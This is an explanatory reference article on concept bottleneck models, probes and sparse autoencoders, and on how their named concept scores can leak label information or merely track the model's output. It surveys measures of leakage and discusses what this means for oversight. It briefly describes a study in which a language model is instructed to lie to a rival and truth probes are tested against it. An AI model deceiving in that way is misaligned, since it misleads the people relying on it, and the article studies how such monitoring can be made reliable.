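# When learned concept features only report the model's output, and what this means for oversight

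## What is a concept feature, and when is it only an output detector?

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input such as a photograph into an answer. These numbers mean nothing to a person on their own. A concept feature is an intermediate number with a human name, such as "curved beak" or "the statement is true". Its value, the concept score, is meant to represent how strongly the named property is present. Researchers build or extract these features so that people can see what an answer was based on and, in some designs, correct it. But a feature may not measure the property it is named after. A "curved beak" score may rise and fall with the species the model is about to predict, whatever the beak looks like.

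Bird recognition is the usual test case, and most of this research uses one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of a curlew, a wading bird with a long, down-curved beak. The true label is the bird's actual species, the model's output is the species it predicts, and the concept is whether the picture shows a curved beak. On an easy photograph all three agree, so they are easily confused. If the curlew has tucked its beak into its feathers, the concept is absent but the label stays the same. If the model misclassifies the bird as a godwit, a similar wader with a nearly straight beak, the output changes but the label and concept do not.

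### Where named concepts appear

The most explicit design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* as a way to let people correct image classifiers. In their bird model, a concept encoder g maps a photograph x to 112 concept scores, and a label predictor f maps those scores to a species, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In an intervention, a person overwrites one of the scores, for example to mark the beak as not curved, and sees how the prediction changes. This works because the prediction depends on the photograph only through the scores.

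Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to match human concept labels, and the label predictor learns separately, from the true concept labels. It meets the encoder's own scores only when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way and then stays fixed, while the label predictor learns from the encoder's scores.
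- In joint training, both parts learn at once. Training minimises the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential version.

The choice matters because only joint training uses errors in predicting the label to update the encoder. An early critique, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), observed that the other two modes do not reward the encoder for learning the label. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that in independent training, the label predictor learns from clean annotations and then has to work with noisy predictions. Sequential training avoids that mismatch, but its label predictor can use any information in the scores.

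The label predictor is often a linear head, a final layer that computes each output as a weighted sum of the features below it. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, found linear layers to be by far the most popular choice. They are appealing because each feature's contribution to the answer is easy to calculate. For example, the contribution of "curved beak" to "curlew" is the feature's score multiplied by its weight for that label. Ordinary classifiers often end in a linear head too, so anyone who names the features below it gets the same kind of readout. The weights show how the features combine, but not whether their names are accurate.

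A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), the encoder computes a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where x is here a vector of activations and σ is a function that keeps most entries of a at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as W_dec a + b_dec. The features have no names until someone inspects the inputs that activate each one most strongly and names it. If a feature in a bird classifier responds to curlews and ibises, "curved beak" and "wading bird" would fit those photographs equally well. For language models, Arad and colleagues separate input features, which capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which influence the words it writes. Output features differ from the output detectors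 defined below, which need only track the model's answer, not influence it.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from the activations of a finished model. For example, one could fit a probe to "curved beak" labels using the activations of an ordinary species classifier. Researchers do the same with language models and labels such as "true" and "false". The model never uses the probe's score, so even a perfect probe shows only that the information is available in the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a study of truth probes, likewise limits its conclusions to what a probe measures.

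### Mutual information and a working definition

Mutual information states how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept score S and a model output O,

I(S; O) = H(O) − H(O | S).

H(O) is the entropy of the output, its uncertainty in bits before the score is known, and H(O | S) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is zero if score and output are unrelated, and it equals H(O) if the score completely determines the output. A conditional version, I(S; C | O), measures how much the score still reveals about the concept C among inputs that received the same output.

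Knab and colleagues found no standard protocol for checking whether concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, so this reference uses its own working definition. A score S named after a concept C is an output detector if its mutual information with the model's output O, I(S; O), is large and its mutual information with C given O, I(S; C | O), is near zero.

In an invented example, a model correctly names every bird in 1,000 photographs, half of curlews and half of godwits. A curved beak is visible in 400 of the curlew photographs, hidden in the other 100, and absent from all the godwit photographs. Two scores are each labelled "curved beak". The first is 1 whenever the model answers "curlew" and 0 otherwise. It matches the concept in 90% of the photographs and carries 0.61 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about it, which would look respectable in a test report. Yet its I(S;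 C | O) is exactly zero, because the score never varies among photographs that get the same answer. The second score responds to the beak itself, and its I(S; C | O) is 0.36 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the concept that remains once the answer is known.

Most published measures reverse the conditioning used in the definition above. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c), where y is the true label, c the true concepts and ĉ the model's concept scores. This is the information about the label that the scores add to the true concepts, and it is above zero for many scores that still represent their concept well. The definition above is narrower because it concerns scores with little information left about their concept. Both quantities have to be estimated from data, which Makonnen and colleagues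 do with the help of additional trained classifiers.

### Four different failures

Of the four failures, the one that produces output detectors is a score that tracks the label itself. The encoder recognises the curlew by its plumage and size and sets "curved beak" accordingly. Such a score predicts the concept well on ordinary photographs, but it is not grounded, meaning that it does not depend on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects interventions. The label predictor has learned to treat the score as evidence of species, so a person who looks at the beak and corrects the score enters a number with a different meaning from the one the predictor learned.

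A concept score can also contain extra information about the label. Suppose "curved beak" scores 0.90 for curlews and 0.97 for ibises. Both scores correctly indicate a curved beak, but the label predictor can use the difference to distinguish the species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this to the training objective, which requires each component to encode its concept but does not prevent it from encoding anything else. A component could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the objective. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Training can push information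 about spread into the tumour-grade score. The score still reports tumour grade, so it is not an output detector, but a doctor who corrects it may also erase the information about spread.

A side channel is an extra input to the label predictor that bypasses the concept scores. Designers usually add one because the concept set is incomplete and accuracy would otherwise suffer. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives a minimal case in which a linear head reads the concepts plus one unnamed neuron that encodes the label. The head is fully transparent and the concept scores may be fully grounded, but the answer does not depend on those scores. Concept embedding models have a less visible side channel. They represent each concept by a vector, and the label predictor uses these vectors, while people see only a single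 score per concept.

The last failure is algebraic. Let h be the activations that an image network produces. If the concept scores are a linear function of them, W_c h, and the label predictor is a linear head W_f, then the output is W_f W_c h. The product W_f W_c is itself a single matrix W, so the output equals W h and can be computed without the concept layer. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. It can occur even when every concept score is correct. The architecture itself does nothing to make the model's answers depend on whether it was trained with sensible concepts or irrelevant ones.

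The literature calls most of this "leakage", but uses the word in more than one sense. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies it to a concept layer that passes on information about the target which the concept labels do not contain. Parisini and colleagues divide leakage into concepts-task leakage, where a score reveals more about the label than the true concept does, and interconcept leakage, where a score reveals too much about other concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses "task leakage" for I(Y; X | C) > 0, which means that the input X contains information about the label Y that the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses the same quantity to describe whether the concept set is complete. That reading seems better, since the formula does not involve a model.

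Papers also use several related terms. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025) distinguishes leakage from "concept shift", in which a model predicts a local property such as beak shape from a feature of the whole image. Some authors describe leakage as "shortcut learning", a broader term for a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Makonnen and colleagues count leakage as one instance of it, while Espinosa Zarlenga warns against conflating the two. "Residual" and "sidepath" both mean a side channel. Knab and colleagues list "reasoning shortcuts" as closely related. These are concepts that satisfy the training objective with unintended meanings, and they can arise even when the label predictor is a set of logical rules.

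### Why correlation with the label settles nothing

A correlation between a concept score and the label does not, on its own, show that the feature is only an output detector, because a good concept score should also correlate with the label. Designers choose concepts that help to identify the species, so if curved beaks distinguish curlews from other birds, an accurate beak detector will correlate closely with the answer "curlew". The concept need not even cause the label. Koh and colleagues mention that swelling in an arthritic knee could predict the severity of the disease without causing it.

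Cases where the concept and the model's output differ can show whether a feature tracks the concept or only detects the output. Jayabahu's study of truth probes is a clear example. In it, a language model has a secret bit that it must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In the ally conversations, the truth and the prescribed answer are always identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether the target is the truth or the answer. The training data therefore can't show which of the two the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In the rival conversations, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks the answer would make opposite predictions.

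Bird data can have the same defect. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled black-winged. These class-level labels depend only on the species, so, as Saralajew and colleagues note, a model that has identified the species can look up every concept without inspecting the bird for it. In the invented example above, class-level labels would mark all 500 curlews as having a curved beak. The score that only repeats the answer would then be right every time, while the genuine beak detector would drop to 90% because it would be marked wrong when the beak was not visible.

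The working definition also fails on such data, because if the output fixes the concept, I(S; C | O) is zero for every possible score. A zero therefore counts against a score only where the concept varies among inputs with the same output. Getting that variation requires labels for individual photographs, including some of curlews with hidden beaks, or pictures in which someone has covered the beak. Distinguishing a score that follows the true label from one that follows the model's output also requires photographs that the model gets wrong. Even then, these tests can only rule a score out. A score that stays high when the beak disappears is not detecting the beak, but one that drops could still be responding to something else near the bird's head.

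## Why does training push concept scores towards the label?

Joint training is the clearest case, because errors in predicting the label change the concept encoder. But concept scores can also pick up label information in other ways, even when the encoder is trained without any labels.

### The gradient on one concept score

For one photograph with true concepts c and true label y, Koh and colleagues minimise

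L = L_Y(f(ℓ), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(ℓ_j, c_j).

Here ℓ_j is the logit of concept j, an unbounded number that the sigmoid function σ converts into a score s_j = σ(ℓ_j) between 0 and 1. Their bird model has a linear head, which takes the logits as input, gives concept j the weight W_kj for species k, and converts the totals into probabilities p_k. Both losses are cross-entropies, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Differentiating L with respect to one logit gives

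∂L/∂ℓ_j = λ(s_j − c_j) + (Σ_k p_k W_kj − W_yj).

Training moves the logit against this gradient. The concept term, λ(s_j − c_j), depends on how far the score is from the concept label. The label term, in the second bracket, compares the head's weight on the concept for the correct species with its average across all species, taken in proportion to their predicted probabilities. This term does not contain c_j, so it pushes the score in whichever direction favours the correct species, whether or not the beak is curved.

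For a concept that is present, the concept term equals −λ(1 − s_j), so it shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 1. The label term shrinks only as the model's predicted probability for the correct species approaches 1. Until then, it keeps moving scores that are already on the correct side of 0.5.

Suppose the head can distinguish curlews from ibises, which both have curved beaks, only by the "curved beak" score. If every bird of both species scores 0.93, the head can do no better than even odds, and the label loss is ln 2, or 0.69, per photograph. If the curlews' score falls to 0.81, both scores still mean "present" and concept accuracy is still 100%. But the logits are now 1.45 for curlews and 2.59 for ibises, and if the two species' weights on the concept differ by 10, the head can give the correct species a probability of 99.7%. The label loss falls from 0.69 to 0.003, while the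 average concept loss rises by only 0.07 before it is multiplied by λ. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for birds, which makes the fall in label loss about 1,000 times the weighted rise in concept loss. Even at λ = 1, their value for knee x-rays, it would be ten times the rise.

A larger λ penalises a wide gap more heavily, but the head can compensate with larger weights. Scores of 0.92 and 0.93 would separate the two species just as well if the weights were about eight times as far apart. This may be why stronger concept supervision reduces leakage without eliminating it. Parisini and colleagues trained models with a range of λ values on several datasets and found that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, the models often failed to learn the label properly.

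The same experiments show how far the label term can move a score when λ is small. In one synthetic task there are two binary concepts, and the label is positive if at least one of them is present. At λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the label than the concept, which comes close to an output detector. Accuracy figures don't always show the damage. On images of simple 3D shapes, models with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 both scored 100% on concepts and on labels. When Parisini and colleagues replaced the scores with the true concept values, the λ = 0.1 model stayed accurate, but the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy was 67 percentage points below that of a head trained on the true concepts.

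A linear head can push the scores further towards the label. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that no weighted sum can express, the encoder can reduce the label loss by building that combination into the scores. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when they made the label a non-linear function of the concepts but kept the head linear.

### Joint training with a single concept

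Early evidence against joint training came from models with only one concept score between the image and the prediction. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues trained such models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. They also predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. Over ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, the true value gave a typical error (root mean square) of 0.59 to 0.80 grades. The joint models' errors were 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 that a joint model reached with all ten concepts. A single score could carry most of what the model could learn about the grade, and it made little difference which concept the score was named after.

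Sequential and independent models, whose encoders get no reward for learning the label, came much closer to the true concept's performance. The researchers suggested that independent training may be the only method that works as intended. The sequential models still had an error 0.02 to 0.09 lower than the true concept's for nine of the ten concepts, and the same error for the tenth. Some of this difference could be harmless, since a continuous score may grade a bone spur more finely than a radiologist's categories do, but it could also be leakage that occurs without joint training.

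Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score. In the bird models, the "wing pattern" score depended on the entire bird, and the "leg colour" score did not depend on the legs. Both joint and independent models showed this, so the label gradient can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that the concept labels were set for each species, so any cue to the species helps predict them. The researchers warned that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, and this evidence is weaker than the single-concept experiment.

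### Why continuous scores leak without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested sequential training with a task in which the concepts should have been useless. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every four and five from both the training and the test images, so both concepts were always false. Even so, a label predictor trained on the encoder's scores was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (A later paper on the same problem, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, retells the experiment with threes and fours.)

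A continuous score contains more information than a yes or no. Scores of 0.02 and 0.04 both mean "not a four", but the image scoring 0.04 is slightly closer to the encoder's boundary between fours and other digits. That distance varies with the shape of the digit. In this experiment, the "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main axis of variation among the images, and position on that axis alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

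Lockhart and colleagues describe how a single-layer encoder projects the input x onto a weight vector w, then applies the sigmoid to the result, w·x. The projection discards every direction except w, but the sigmoid preserves the order of the points along it. Two classes at different positions along w therefore remain separable in the score, even if both are on the same side of the concept boundary. To test this, they drew points from four clusters and assigned labels that the concept did not help predict. They then predicted each label from the points with the most similar scores, which avoided training a second network. Continuous scores predicted the labels well, while scores rounded to 0 or 1 were no better than chance.

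The table gives label accuracy for their experiments and those of Mahinpei and colleagues.

| Task | Binary concepts | Continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit, both concepts always false (Lockhart and colleagues) | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| Four clusters, concept unrelated to label (Lockhart and colleagues) | 49.5% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic points, three mutually exclusive concepts (Mahinpei and colleagues) | 74.5% | 95.9% |
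| Odd or even digit, 1 random concept (Mahinpei and colleagues) | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| Odd or even digit, 100 random concepts (Mahinpei and colleagues) | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The amount of leakage depends on details unrelated to the concepts. In the task with three exclusive concepts, adding a sigmoid to the encoder's output reduced accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%, because it squeezed the data into a shape that was harder to separate.

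With this kind of leakage, unlike the joint-training kind, no term in the encoder's loss moves the score towards the label. The extra information is therefore whatever the encoder failed to discard, and the label predictor uses the part that helps predict the label. Almudévar and colleagues also found such leftover information in jointly trained models. In a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, the concept representations removed 21% of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation, beyond what the concepts explained, although orientation had no bearing on the label. Leftover information alone is unlikely to turn a score into a detector of the model's output, but it can make concepts look more relevant to the label than they are.

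For the random concepts in the table, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image fell on. These concepts have no meaning, yet 100 of them in binary form predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy. They concluded that leakage may always be an issue, whatever form the scores take. But Lockhart and colleagues attribute leakage entirely to continuous scores, and Parisini and colleagues say that independently trained models with binary scores have no leakage by definition.

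Much of this disagreement is about what "leakage" means. A binary score that always matches its concept label carries no information beyond that label, so the leakage measure of Makonnen and colleagues, I(y; ĉ | c), is zero for it. The random planes show a separate problem, that enough meaningless concepts can jointly identify the class. Using binary scores therefore removes one way for information about the class to leak, but good accuracy with them is not evidence that the concepts are relevant. Real encoders also make mistakes, so binary scores can still leak if the mistakes are more common in some classes than in others.

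The 2021 results have held up, and they apply to newer designs. One such design, the label-free concept bottleneck model, uses no human concept labels. Instead, a language model proposes the concepts, an image-text model scores each picture against them, and a label predictor then learns from the scores. Parisini and colleagues expect these models to leak in the same way as sequential ones, because the order of training is the same. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* turns the idea behind the digit experiment into a general test. The test shuffles the concept labels across the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or its label, and retrains the model. Any accuracy above chance is then leakage. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage in its tests, so the problem is not inevitable.

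### When the concept set is incomplete

The pressure on the scores is strongest when the named concepts do not contain enough information to predict the label. In the notation used earlier, this means that I(Y; X | C) is above zero. A label predictor that knows only the true concepts can't reduce its average cross-entropy below H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known. For a label predictor that uses the scores S instead, the limit is

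average label loss ≥ H(Y | S) ≥ H(Y | C, S) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; S | C).

So for the loss to fall n bits below H(Y | C), the scores must contain at least n bits of label information that the concepts lack. The scores are computed from the input, so I(Y; S | C) cannot exceed I(Y; X | C). Leakage can therefore contribute no more than the size of the gap in the concept set.

Mahinpei and colleagues built a small example with three independent concepts, each present half the time. The label is positive if at least two are present. The model gets concept labels for only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the label, and when they disagree, the label depends on the third. H(Y | C) is therefore half a bit, and a predictor given the true values of the two concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.875. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher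 than a random negative one, with ties counted as half.) A jointly trained model with just these two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.999.

The two named scores contained the missing information. Each predicted the third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, whereas a pure score would have had an AUROC of 0.5. Each also still predicted its own concept with an AUROC of at least 0.97, so an ordinary test of concept accuracy would have shown little wrong. These scores leak information about another concept, but they are not output detectors. The researchers then added an unnamed third score to capture the missing concept, but it did not do so reliably. Its AUROC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across repeated runs.

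Almudévar and colleagues found a much larger effect on MPI3D, a dataset of images of a robot arm holding objects. The task was to identify the object's shape, and the researchers left out of the concept set one relevant factor, the arm's horizontal position. Ordinary concept bottleneck models reached 99.9% accuracy, while two variants whose label predictors receive only binary concept predictions reached 24%. All the models predicted the concepts perfectly, so about three quarters of the ordinary models' accuracy depended on information outside the named concepts. On CUB, where the researchers withheld more than half of the attribute groups, the ordinary model scored 77.6% and the two binary variants 75.5% and 73.5%. An incomplete concept set encourages leakage, but how much accuracy depends on leakage varies greatly between datasets.

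Parisini and colleagues tested this more broadly by removing concepts from five datasets and training models at three levels of concept supervision. Leakage was higher with the incomplete concept set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Raising λ was not generally enough to prevent leakage, which fits the inequality above. As long as the label loss has some weight, training rewards the model for passing the missing information through the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is not always bad.

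### Neural collapse in the last layer

Ordinary classifiers have no concept loss, and in those the label can shape the features even more completely. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training images. They trained 480 networks from three families on seven image datasets, and found four changes in the last layer of features, just before the linear classifier:

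- The features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall centre, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1).
- The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The classifier's decision becomes equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

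The gradient of the label loss helps to explain this. With respect to the last-layer features h, it is Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y, where w_k is the weight vector for class k, p_k is the predicted probability of that class, and y is the labelled class. Two photographs of curlews with the same predicted probabilities therefore get exactly the same push towards the curlew weights, however different the birds look. The label loss does nothing to keep their features apart, and the penalties on large weights that are standard in training favour removing the difference. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) gives theoretical support for the idea that collapse is more than a quirk of particular networks.

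This matters for any concept that varies within a class. Suppose someone fits a linear "curved beak" probe v·h to the last layer of a species classifier. The variance of its score among curlews is vᵀΣ_W v, where Σ_W is the within-class covariance of the features. Under complete collapse Σ_W is zero, so every curlew gets the same score, whether or not its beak is visible. I(S; C | O) is then also zero, and the probe is an output detector, however carefully its training data was labelled. A concept bottleneck model has some protection if its concept labels vary within a class, because the concept loss then penalises collapse, but class-level labels remove that protection.

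Real networks do not collapse completely. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the same collapse does not appear on test images, using a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This limit is important because an overseer would mostly be looking at new inputs.

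Even on training images, the remaining variation can be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a network on the merged labels until its features appeared to have collapsed into five points. Each point contained two smaller clusters, which were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. The researchers separated these clusters and fitted a linear classifier to the result. This recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

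So collapse may make a within-class concept hard to see without erasing it. Mutual information does not depend on scale, so a score that differs by only a thousandth between visible and hidden beaks could in principle still be used to tell them apart perfectly, though a person reading scores to two decimal places would miss the difference. It is also unclear how far the CIFAR-10 result extends, since airplanes and dogs differ far more than two photographs of the same species.

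Earlier layers should be a better place to look. In trained networks, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation falls from layer to layer. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a law in which the ratio shrinks by a similar factor at each layer, and the total decline depends mainly on the network's depth relative to its width. The derivation covers only networks without non-linear functions between the layers, so the exact law may not hold for practical models. But it agrees with the observed trend, and suggests that a probe on a middle layer has more within-class variation to work with than one on the last layer.

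Language models behave differently. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) treated the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the class and measured how features near the end of the network vary. In 13 of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, 79–91% of the variance was between contexts that lead to the same next token; in the other, GPT-2 XL, it was 69%. The share did not depend consistently on model size, although the largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. During training, the share of variance between broad categories of token did not move steadily towards collapse. It rose quickly, then fell, and partly recovered in most of the Pythia models.

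Abrahao argues that the features have to retain context because the choice of token depends on it. For categories of two tokens, he proves that the spread of features within a category must be at least proportional to I(token; context | category), the information that context provides about which of the two comes next. He only conjectures this for larger categories, but the measured spread between tokens in the same category followed this quantity in every model he tested.

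These results make it less likely that a probe on a language model can detect only the next token. They do not guarantee that any particular concept is available, because the lower bound covers only information that the choice of token depends on. It does not cover properties that have no effect on the output, such as whether the beak is hidden when a model predicts a bird's species.

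## How can label information in concept scores be measured?

Concept accuracy is a poor indicator of leakage. The two 3D-shapes models described above had equal accuracy until true concept values replaced their scores. Parisini and colleagues also examined two other such pairs. In each, one label predictor also did worse on the true concept values than a predictor trained on those values, by 14 percentage points in one pair and 30 in the other. Several measures therefore test for label information directly. Most compare the predicted scores with the true concepts, and one involves retraining the model on concepts that contain no information.

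### Concept-task and interconcept leakage

The concept-task leakage score (CTL) of Parisini and colleagues measures how much more a predicted score reveals about the label than the true concept does. For concept i,

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

A model's CTL is the average over its concepts. A negative difference means the score contains less information about the label than it should. Parisini and colleagues attribute this to poor concept learning and count the difference as zero.

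For example, suppose a label has two equally common values and a concept is present half the time. Two balanced binary variables that agree with probability p share 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the true concept agrees with the label 75% of the time and the predicted score agrees with it 95% of the time, the concept carries 0.19 bits about the label and the score carries 0.71, an excess of 0.52 bits. The CTL is also 0.52 because H(y) is 1 bit.

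Dividing by H(y) keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it makes scores from different tasks hard to compare. With 200 equally common species, H(y) is 7.64 bits, so the same excess of 0.52 bits gives a CTL of 0.07. Parisini and colleagues use the scores to compare models, not to set a threshold for acceptable leakage.

Their second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

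ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

Real concepts often occur together, as black wings and black tails do, so ICL counts only the overlap between predicted scores that exceeds the overlap between the true concepts. The original formula divides the predicted overlap by the entropies of the predicted scores, and the true overlap by the entropies of the true concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) divides both overlaps by the entropies of the predicted scores, which can give a different result. For example, suppose two predicted scores share 0.2 bits and so do the two true concepts, but each predicted score has 0.5 bits of entropy and each true concept has 1 bit. The original ICL is then 0.2, and the later version is zero.

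Espinosa Zarlenga defines interconcept leakage slightly differently, by comparing the score for one concept with the true value of another: I(Ĉi; Cj) > I(Ci; Cj). At least one copy of the paper has I(Ĉi; Ci) > I(Ci; Ci) instead, perhaps because of a conversion error. That condition is impossible, because I(Ci; Ci) equals H(Ci), the most information any variable can carry about Ci. The second variable in each term should evidently be the other concept, Cj, which is named in one of the paper's figure captions.

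Concept scores can have a high ICL because they share information about the label, so a high ICL does not prove that they contain information about each other's concepts. Suppose that two concepts each agree with the label 75% of the time and are otherwise unrelated, so they share 0.05 bits. If their scores each agree with the label 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, the scores share 0.55 bits. Their ICL is the difference, 0.50 bits. This may help explain why Moreau and colleagues found that CTL and ICL rose together in a jointly trained news classifier.

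Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbours, which avoids training another classifier. They then tested whether the measures correlate with how much less accurate a model's label predictor is on the true concept values than a predictor trained on those values. Across eight versions of five datasets, CTL's correlation with this accuracy gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in all eight. ICL's correlation was significant in five, and that of an older measure, the oracle impurity score, in three. Computing the oracle impurity score involves training small networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' scores. This score was also well above zero for independently trained binary models, which have no leakage by construction, while CTL and ICL stayed close to zero.

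CTL has two important limitations. First, it can be high for a score that still represents its concept perfectly, such as one that is always above 0.5 when the beak is curved but takes slightly different values for curlews and ibises. A high CTL therefore doesn't distinguish a concept score with extra label information from an output detector. Second, CTL can be zero for a score that doesn't represent its concept at all. Suppose a "curved beak" score is a copy of the label with a random quarter of its values flipped. It agrees with the label 75% of the time, as often as the true concept does in the example above, so its CTL is zero.

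The second problem matters more if developers train against the measure. Moreau and colleagues added a squared version of CTL to the training loss and reported a large reduction in leakage. The squared term also penalises scores that contain less information about the label than the true concept does. But a noisy copy of the label could also keep this term low, and only the separate concept loss would discourage it. A low CTL is therefore weaker evidence after such training than in a model that wasn't trained on it.

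### Conditioning on the true concepts

The measure of Makonnen and colleagues, I(y; ĉ | c), does detect the noisy copy of the label. It measures what the scores add once the true concepts are known, and here they add 0.14 bits. For a single concept, the two measures are related by

I(y; ĉ | c) = I(y; ĉ, c) − I(y; c) ≥ I(y; ĉ) − I(y; c).

Before normalisation, the conditional measure is therefore never smaller than the excess that CTL uses. It can also be calculated for all the scores together. Two scores might each be unrelated to the label but determine it in combination, which CTL would miss if calculated one concept at a time.

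Makonnen and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

- They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores.
- They calibrate both classifiers, so that a stated probability of 80% is right about 80% of the time.
- They average the negative logarithm of the probability that each classifier gives to the correct label, and subtract the second average from the first.

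The result depends on how good the classifiers are. A weak first classifier exaggerates leakage, because the scores then seem to add information that was already in the concepts. A weak second classifier hides leakage, and if it overfits, the estimate can be negative, although the true quantity can't be.

The researchers tested the procedure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control how much information leaked. They used 30 levels of leakage, 50 or 200 concepts, and between 500 and 10,000 examples. The estimates fell as leakage fell in nearly every setting, but some were erratic and a few were negative. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. These results are good evidence that the measure follows trends in leakage, but weaker evidence that any single estimate is accurate.

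Any measure that trains its own classifier may partly measure what that classifier can do. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give an extreme example from a related field, using a measure that trains a network to reproduce a model's answers from an explanation. With one choice of training loss, the network matched 97.6% of the answers when the explanation was random, and only 9% when it was exactly right. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is less exposed to this problem because both of its classifiers receive the true concepts, but the second still has more inputs to fit.

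### What class-level labels hide

CTL and the conditional measure both treat the concept labels as the truth, so any defects in the labels affect both measures. In the invented set of 500 curlews and 500 godwits, 100 of the curlews have hidden beaks and the model names every bird correctly. When each photograph has its own label, CTL identifies a score that only repeats the model's answer. The true concept shares 0.61 bits with the species, while that score shares the full 1 bit, so its CTL is 0.39. A genuine beak detector has a CTL of zero.

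With class-level labels, the concept label is identical to the species label and shares 1 bit with it. Both scores now have a CTL of zero. The conditional measure is also zero because the concept labels leave no uncertainty about the species.

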